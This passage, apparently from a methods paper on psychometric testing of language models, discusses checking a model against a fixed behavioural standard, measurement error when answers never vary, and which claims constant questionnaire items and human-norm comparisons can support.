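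The same rule can support a decision even when a language model's answers have no variance. Suppose a model should recommend seeing a doctor in at least 95% of conversations about certain symptoms, and it does so in all $n$ conversations tested. If every value of $\pi$ was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model meets the standard is $1 - 0.95^{\,n+1}$. That is 66% after 20 conversations and 96% after 60. With Hambleton and Novick's loss values, the model passes after 42.

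This works only if the 42 conversations are a fair sample of the situations the standard covers. Forty-two runs of one prompt would not be enough, and neither would 42 agreements with "I advise people to see a doctor", because questionnaire answers match behaviour poorly. Borrowed personality questionnaires are a bad starting point for another reason that Hambleton and Novick mention: the developers chose items that people answer differently, so the questionnaires may have only one or two items, or none, for many of the relevant situations.

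A check against a fixed standard still needs a measure of error, and one exists for single respondents. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) uses "reliability" broadly to mean the consistency of scores over repeated measurements. Coefficients such as alpha are one way to express this consistency. Another is the conditional standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores one test taker would get if measured repeatedly. It doesn't require other respondents, so it is still defined when everyone gives the same answer.

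The researcher has to decide what may change between repetitions, and Lee and Harris stress that no choice is right for every purpose. Suppose a model answers an item with a 4 in every run, but answers five equivalent wordings of it with 4, 4, 3, 2 and 4. Its standard error is 0 over runs and 0.89 over wordings. The 0 is correct if the claim is about that exact prompt. If the claim is about the model's attitude, the wording has to vary, and probably the order of the answer options too. Even a small standard error doesn't rule out a constant bias, such as a preference for high numbers, because a constant bias adds no variation between repetitions.

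### Claims that survive constant items

Researchers can use a constant item to describe what the model answered and under which conditions. For example, GPT-4-Turbo denied sadistic cruelty on every item in 401 runs without personas, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and its average of 1.00 accurately summarizes those answers. How general such a description can be depends on what the researchers varied. If the answers stay the same across 100 wordings and both option orders, researchers can say that the model denies cruelty whenever someone asks about it in a questionnaire. They would need to observe the model's behavior to say that it isn't cruel.

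An item that the model always answers the same way can't support a claim about the questionnaire's factor structure, or a claim that the questionnaire is reliable for the model in the sense of separating one respondent from another. If a researcher removes 18 such items and finds five factors in the rest, the analysis doesn't show which factors the 18 belong to. A failed factor analysis also doesn't prove that the model has no traits.

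Comparisons with human norms are the unsupported claims most likely to go unnoticed, because they can still be calculated when a model's answers never vary. If people average 2.5 on an anxiety scale with a standard deviation of 1, a model that always scores 4 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than 93% of people in a normal distribution. The calculation uses only the human standard deviation, so the model's zero variance doesn't trigger an error message. But "more anxious than 93% of people" assumes that the score reflects anxiety in the model as it does in people, and the usual test of that assumption requires answers that vary. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety presupposes a continuing self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that current language models have either.

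The answers themselves can still be compared with people's answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and that their scores were more concentrated. It uses the human data as a benchmark for the distribution of answers, not as evidence that models and people are psychologically equivalent. In the example above, a researcher can report that the model scored 1.5 points above the human average without deciding whether the model has any anxiety to measure.
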